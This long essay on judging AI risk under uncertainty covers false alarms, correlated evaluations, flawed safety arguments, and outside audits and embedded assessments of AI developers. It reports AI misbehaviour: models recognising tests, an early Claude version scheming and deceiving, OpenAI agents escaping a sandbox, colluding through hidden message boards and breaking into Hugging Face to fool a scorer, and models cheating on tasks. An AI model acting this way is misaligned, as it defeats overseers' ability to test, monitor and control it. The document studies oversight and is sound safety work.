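A model's awareness that it is being tested can cause false alarms too. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, in which case ignoring the text would be right. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise found that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. If such confusion raised the false-positive rate in the worked example from 5% to 30%, a positive result would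 lift the probability only to about 10%.

### Why a second evaluator may add almost nothing

The 88% figure after two positives assumes the tests make their mistakes independently. Two teams that use the same prompts, scoring and model version will mostly make the same mistakes. Suppose the second team's result repeats the first team's nine times in ten, for reasons unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, and is independent the rest of the time. A second positive then raises the probability from 39% to 40%, and a second clean result lowers it from 2.2% to 2.1%. A regulator that treated the two teams as independent would be badly overconfident whether both results were positive or both were clean.

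Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse because it can mislead both teams. Even if the tests were independent, clearing the model would take nine clean results from tests with 10% sensitivity.

Volkswagen's diesels posed a simple form of the same problem. They were built to recognise the official test, so more laboratories running it would also have found them clean. Measuring emissions on the road exposed the cheating. In Flint, the hospital's blood tests added more evidence than another round of water samples would have, because they couldn't share the water tests' sampling errors. OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that the company finds fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits more convincing together than any of them alone.

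A regulator that can afford two evaluations should usually pay for two different methods rather than for two teams to run the same test. Repeating a test is still worthwhile if the regulator is worried about a mistake in carrying it out or a dishonest report, rather than a bad method.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Some official estimates are so low that the threshold seems out of reach. TEPCO put the yearly chance of containment failure at little more than 1 in 100 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a figure like this is only the probability of disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

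P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in a million, but the argument for that figure has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The sound case contributes just under 1 in a million to the total risk, and the flawed case contributes 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If clearing a dangerous system were 100,000 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the threshold for blocking would be about 1 in 100,000, so the correction would change the decision from clearing the system to blocking it.

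A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers never reach retraction. They sort the mistakes into three kinds:

- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.
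- Model: the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.
- Theory: Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

TEPCO's omission of earthquakes and tsunamis was a model error.

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues worked out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far higher than the physicists' estimate. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions,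 and people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year, so an outsider can correctly identify a flaw in a risk judgement even when the system is not dangerous.

Ord and colleagues concede that doubt about an argument doesn't always push the risk estimate up. It raises an estimate close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher, and lowers an estimate close to certainty in the same way. A harder problem is that nobody knows how likely disaster would be if the argument were flawed. If that probability is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 1,000, the correction in the example vanishes. A critic therefore needs to point to a plausible way in which a mistake could lead to harm, not just to the possibility of a mistake.

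Extremely small probability estimates still deserve suspicion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had analysed the larger collider near Geneva spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^-40. No human argument is nearly that reliable. The published analysis was more persuasive than the number, because it gave three lines of defence, and a flaw in one would not invalidate the others. Black holes made in the collider should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, the fast-growing kind would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

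Outside scrutiny can help a developer for the same reason. If independent reviewers, such as METR for AI risk reports, cut the chance of a serious flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in 500,000, and the system meets the threshold.

### How often alarms have proved false

A regulator applying the rule also needs to know how often warnings are wrong. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, examines 88 alleged examples of needless health or environmental regulation. They came from a literature search and interviews with experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk didn't exist.

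Hansen and Tickner found that only four of the 88 cases were false alarms: a maize disease that American officials expected to return in force in 1971, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, slow approval of food irradiation, and the US swine flu vaccination of 1976. They classed 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. In another 11, no regulator had acted. Critics had defined the risk too narrowly in 7 cases, and 6 were trade-offs between risks. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precaution.

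The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, false alarms would outnumber real risks 36 to 28. The classification is also disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study had labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" without demonstrated harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group writing on Cambridge Network, complained that the definition excludes scares on which no regulator acted. It therefore leaves out the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell. And because the study began with risks that critics had called false alarms, it can't show what share of all regulatory actions were mistaken. It does show that many of the risks on critics'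 lists were real.

The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can come from a sensible decision. In early 1976, a new flu strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one soldier died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) proposed vaccinating the whole country. It argued in a memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness" (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). In other words, L was much larger than C. President Gerald Ford agreed and asked Congress for $135 million. The previous two flu pandemics had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented losses on that scale, the threshold was only about 2% to 3%, and a pandemic may well have seemed more likely than that.

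The pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme on December 16 after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among the more than 40 million people who had been vaccinated. About 450 of them developed it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine 'Fiasco'*. The government also faced more than 4,100 lawsuits, and Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. The original estimate of C included none of these consequences.

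Sencer, the CDC's director at the time, lost his job over the programme but still maintained that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. That argument supports the March decision better than it supports what followed. Investigators found no spread beyond the base. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and the four who fell ill had only minor symptoms. Both findings should have lowered the estimate. One of the CDC's advisers had also suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared. Others raised the serious objection that distribution would then take too long, but the minutes show no real discussion of the idea.

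### Who knows more, and who reports it

The best argument for deferring to insiders is that they have more information. A developer knows how it trained the model, can run thousands of tests and can spot an artefact that an outsider would mistake for a danger. An outsider with limited access is less likely to detect a real danger, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

But others see only what the insider chooses to report. Suppose a developer's own test catches 90% of dangerous models, with the same 5% false-positive rate. An honest clean report would lower the probability of danger from 5% to about 0.6%, well below the outsider's 2.2%. If the developer reported only half of its positive results and called the other models safe, its clean report would lower the probability only to 2.9%, and the outsider's worse test would be more informative. If it reported only a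 quarter of them, the probability would be 4% after a clean report, which would no longer be enough to clear the model. A developer can have much the same effect without fraud, by rerunning a test only after a bad result.

When such a developer does report danger, though, its report is as strong as an honest developer's, because it withholds true and false alarms alike. So a regulator should take an insider's warning very seriously while discounting an insider's reassurance. Thiokol's engineers, for example, had nothing to gain by opposing the Challenger launch.

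Outsiders have their own biases. A campaign group or rival company may publish only alarming results. Selective publication can mislead even when the testers are unbiased. If twenty groups independently test a harmless model, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag it. If only the groups that flag it publish, the regulator won't see any of the clean results. Regulators should give outside evidence less weight when they can't find out how many tests were run.

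Outsiders are strongest when they check an insider's argument rather than compete with the insider's knowledge of the system. Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in a collider's safety case without running the collider. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that each criticise the other's work.

### The burden of proof, and who sets the costs

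The burden of proof falls on whoever loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the worked example, that is the developer, because the starting probability of 5% is already above the threshold, so the model stays off the market until a good test clears it. If the starting probability were 0.1%, the burden would fall on the critic. A rule that always puts the burden on the same side therefore depends on assumptions about the starting probability and the costs.

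A regulator that demanded 95% certainty of danger before stopping anything would be treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, which is very hard to defend when the risk is catastrophic. The precautionary principle is meant to prevent this error, but it has weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 Rio declaration, as quoted in *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology*, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That only rules out a threshold near 100%. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* points out that a principle of this negative kind gives no method for weighing costs and benefits. Stronger versions do prescribe a response, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, objects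 that they forbid both action and inaction, since both carry risks. The 1976 vaccination, for example, was a precaution that harmed people.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse the possible disaster, the less evidence anyone should need before taking a warning seriously, and applies this to both Challenger and AI. The formula supports this principle, because a larger L lowers the threshold. But it also means that anyone who claims a large enough disaster could stop anything on almost no evidence, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply for AI as a whole, but a regulator judging a particular model still needs evidence about that model.

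Having options besides stopping and releasing eases much of the conflict. If a short pause would prevent the same harm at a tenth of the cost of a ban, the threshold in the worked example drops from 3.2% to about 0.3%. A permanent ban should therefore require stronger evidence than a delay for further tests.

None of this determines how large C and L are. Test results can inform an estimate of deaths or lost income, but they can't show how many lost medical discoveries would balance one death, or how much weight to give people not yet born. Philosophers have long argued over whether scientists should let such values influence how much evidence they require. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argues that they should not. He thinks analysts should report probabilities and their uncertainty, and decision-makers should apply the values openly. Critics reply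 that analysts have to choose models and assumptions long before they have a probability to report. MacGillivray suggests running several models and showing how much the result changes, which seems right where time allows. Opponents of regulation also object to hidden value choices. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complains that agencies bury policy choices inside their risk assessments.

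The people who choose the numbers often don't bear both C and L in full. Suppose a developer would bear all of C but only a tenth of L, and strangers would bear the rest. Its own threshold would then be 25% rather than 3.2%. It could accept every outside test, agree that its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and still prefer to release it. More evidence would not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides already agree about the probability. Someone with authority over the developer has to set the threshold, but the three state laws leave it to the developer.

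## Outside examination of AI developers

In the worked example, an honest developer's clean result was more reassuring than an outside group's because the developer had the better test. In practice, developers often have better tests because they have more access. A developer can study its model at every stage of training and ask its engineers what went wrong. Outsiders with the same access could run the better test and report the result honestly, so the terms on which developers grant access matter a great deal.

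### From an interface to a desk in the office

Most outside tests run through an API, which lets an evaluator send requests to a model and receive its answers. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version of it with fewer safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Such a test can show what a model is able to do when someone tries to draw out its abilities, but not how the company uses the model on its own computers or whether an earlier version behaved worse.

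An outside tester's advice also doesn't bind the developer. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often in the tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic included the advice in the report it published with the model. It blamed much of the behaviour on a training fault that had left the model too ready to follow harmful instructions, said it had largely corrected this, and released a later version in May 2025. Both companies' judgements may well have been right, since they concerned different versions. But Anthropic alone decided that the fault was fixed, and it could release the model without Apollo's agreement.

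Outside examiners can use a developer's test logs and incident reports to discover that a reassuring result came from a weak test, but these records leave out whatever nobody wrote down. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they use and monitor AI internally.

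Evaluators who work on site can ask the people who built a system how it works, test it while it is running, and check the answers and the results against the documentation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside evaluators used this kind of access in 2026 to test how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). The evaluators found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its live safeguards.

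*Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes checks on how a developer ran its own tests from checks that use independent methods. Both are useful, but an evaluator who only retraces the developer's steps will miss whatever the developer's method misses. Deeper access lets evaluators use more methods.

### Four levels of assurance

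Anyone reading an audit needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this:

- AAL-1 matches the best outside assessments at the time of the proposal in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one system, for example whether the model it received gives dangerous help. It can say little about how the company behaves.
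- AAL-2 needs more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. It covers the company as a whole, so an auditor could find that staff don't follow their own safety rules. A company determined to mislead the auditor might still succeed.
- AAL-3 would take still less for granted, but would not exclude serious deception.
- AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter.

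Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. No auditor can therefore promise yet that a developer isn't hiding something important. Some of the co-authors work for groups that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo, and stand to gain if demand grows, but they openly acknowledge what the assessments can't yet do.

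An evaluator's level of access matters most when the findings are reassuring, since a developer rarely has a reason to fake a danger. A false alarm is more likely to come from a faulty test. Deeper access helps identify these errors too, because the developer's engineers can show the evaluator that a supposed danger came from a broken tool or a misread log.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

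### An embedded assessment, step by step

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access close to an employee's. The first at a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. Other industries have long had similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, but an AI evaluator needs a contract, which the developer is free not to sign. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a contract should settle.

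The developer and the outside examiners first agree on the scope of the examination. Charnock and colleagues want it to cover at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from reaching, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. They include models that are still in training, because warning signs can come and go. During one stretch of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. Other troubling behaviour can appear midway through training and leave no visible trace in the released model. If the scope covers only finished models, the examiners won't find this behaviour.

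Evaluators then need access to systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues would give them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They would also have the developer grant further requests by default and explain any refusal. Developers usually worry most that evaluators will carry their secrets to a rival. They can reduce that risk with company laptops, supervised rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Even when evaluators have generous access, employees may censor themselves in front of them or move a conversation to a channel they can't read.

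The developer can also influence the result through timing. If it decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose a time when it expects good results, and if they come on a fixed schedule, it has time to prepare. A short visit also ends on the agreed date, even if the evaluators have just found something odd. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Evaluators who work beside the same people for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them, so colleagues based elsewhere should review their findings.

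The contract should also protect evaluators from lawsuits over testing within the agreed scope, preserve their right to act as whistleblowers, and deal with payment and conflicts of interest.

A developer can most easily suppress a finding at the publication stage. Its contract with the evaluators may allow no public report at all, or only a notice that an assessment took place, which readers could mistake for a sign that the assessment found no problems. The contract may also let the developer withdraw before the findings are published. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

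If the contract doesn't specify who must act on a serious finding, the evaluators can only tell the developer and hope it responds. Charnock and colleagues propose making a named senior executive, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for the response. That executive may play the finding down or lack the authority to impose a costly fix, so serious or unresolved concerns would go on to the board or another oversight body. A similar duty to pass concerns upward might have brought the Challenger engineers' objections to the officials who could have delayed the launch.

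A board can order a company to stop, which an evaluator cannot do. But it is still part of the company, and Charnock and colleagues leave open which findings should reach it. Their proposal also lets the developer decline a recommendation if it publishes its reasons. They would add a government body only at a later stage, because developers might refuse to host voluntary assessments that could end with a regulator. That is realistic, but until then the developer's own board has the final say, with no rule for when a finding should prevail.

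### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It found that its own agents were responsible on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident. (California has since sued OpenAI.)

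On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises. They planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed to answer, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover.

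The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set of almost 1,200, covering agents that had used an unauthorised message board. To check that this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

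OpenAI and the outside team published separate reports on August 26. OpenAI's report covered a longer period, and in it the company admitted that early signals could have led to a faster response. The outside team added a detailed account of what the agents were trying to do. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program for their exercises worked, so that they could fool it into accepting their answers as legitimate. News reports had often described the break-in as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours.

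Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the agents' exact instructions. METR described the important part, which was that the agents had to use one specified flaw in each target program and would fail if they used any other method. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, which makes it harder to dismiss the incident as a misunderstanding.

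The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but couldn't search for it themselves. The agreed dates excluded most of the period since May in which agents had used unauthorised message boards, and all of the period after July 13, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, so OpenAI remained the judge of whether something similar could happen again. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify it.

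The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they handed most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reported that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied. Although the investigators came from outside OpenAI, they relied mainly on an OpenAI model, so its errors could have affected both the company's understanding and theirs.

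METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but it was not fully independent because it relies on developers to invite it in. It knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and it acknowledged that this had influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions.

### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

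In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks in its offices and permissions comparable to those of its own risk team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access."

On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes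 any problems. The accord imposes no legal duty. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that President Donald Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies later agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline, later receive a damning report and still release its next model.

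Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Since October, six METR researchers have had company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October.

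OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.
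- Transluce, an AI research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

Critics objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors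 can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, complained in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms.

The critics are right about the pledge, because employees don't usually need the company's approval to have a serious conversation with a colleague. The work could still be valuable. Apollo's questions are hard and important, and OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone ask them. A more serious gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. State attorneys general could use evidence from such a check, because they can sue developers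 that violate their safety frameworks.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report. But if an engineer describes an undocumented danger, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

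The rights to publish and redact have varied widely within a single year:

| Work | Who controls publication | What the developer can remove | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four developers, early 2026 | METR, without needing their approval | Some supporting context, without a public note of each omission | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post | No separate limit stated | METR |
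| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms | Any other non-public information, but METR could say whether important material was missing | METR |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the removals | CNA |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | METR, and Anthropic can't block it | Narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; METR can describe and dispute removals | UA.News |
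| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Apollo will publish two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | thezvi |

The autumn agreements are better than most of the earlier ones because readers can learn that something is missing and how much it matters. An evaluator may have to leave out proof, but it can still warn that its conclusion rests on evidence outsiders can't see. Developers grant all these rights voluntarily, however, so one that dislikes a report can offer worse terms for the next.

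### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release.

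Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes. Testers can then measure what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals. The university group in the invented case might not have been able to measure this.

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint tests of the company's safeguards against biological misuse. It also reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The CAISI team first thought the flaws would be useless to an attacker, but after further work it found a way to exploit them that succeeded about half the time.

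Neither body can block a release. Both test under voluntary agreements, and the British government set up its institute as a research organisation rather than a regulator. A White House executive order in June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement, under which companies can submit models for tests of their hacking abilities. The government seeks up to 30 days' access to models it classes as "covered frontier models", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models*. Under all these arrangements, a developer can decline the test, or take it and disregard the result.

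The day after the order, OpenAI proposed making federal evaluation mandatory for the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release them (CSO Online (2026)). Because regulators couldn't block a release, a false alarm wouldn't keep a harmless model off the market, but a developer would also remain free to ignore a correct warning.

The White House has also made government judgements harder to check. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for vetting models before release and had shared the details only with selected companies. Smaller AI companies objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). There may be good reasons to keep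 individual test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them. But when the whole framework is secret, a scientist who suspects that the government has cleared a dangerous model can't examine the standard it used, and neither can a small company that thinks the government has wrongly judged its model dangerous.

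## Expert review of a developer's risk report

A developer that publishes a risk report gives outsiders an argument they can challenge, which the White House has not done with its secret framework. Without running new tests, a reviewer can list the claims that the conclusion depends on, check the evidence for each, and ask whether the conclusion would still hold if one of them were wrong. This can expose an unsupported step or a summary that overstates a result, but it can't reveal a danger that nobody has measured, so someone still has to test the model.

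METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way since October 2025. It rates each major claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. METR can use evidence from any source for the last rating, so it can reject Anthropic's reasoning and still accept the claim. It grades faults as minor, significant or critical. A critical fault would probably make METR reject the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical faults in its first three reviews.

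### October 2025: a wrong answer on a checklist

The first review covered sabotage risk, the chance that a model acting against its developer's intentions contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself to computers outside the company. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk because they were unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide their actions during such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

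METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Several concerned whether Anthropic had trained the model on the content of its written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who only tested the finished model could easily have missed this training pressure.

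An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had rewritten passages that METR criticised. METR still thought the model might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning it, and that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't very capable.

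METR also had to take much of Anthropic's information on trust. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one before publishing its review. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown. A developer set on misleading its reviewers would probably have succeeded. The review also came out five months after Anthropic had released Opus 4, too late to affect the decision to release it.

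### March 2026: would the tests have caught a dangerous model?

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and rested on four main claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rated them as follows:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
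| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and planning, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

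METR accepted that Anthropic's assessment had found no problems, but wasn't sure it would have detected any that existed. The assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as such. When a test is likely to miss problems, a clean result is only weak evidence that there are none.

METR also pointed to mild misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not used identical procedures for the two. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. None of this is evidence of a secret plan, but an assessment that missed mild misbehaviour might also have missed something worse.

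One of Anthropic's errors had made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that those experiments had methodological problems and the real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

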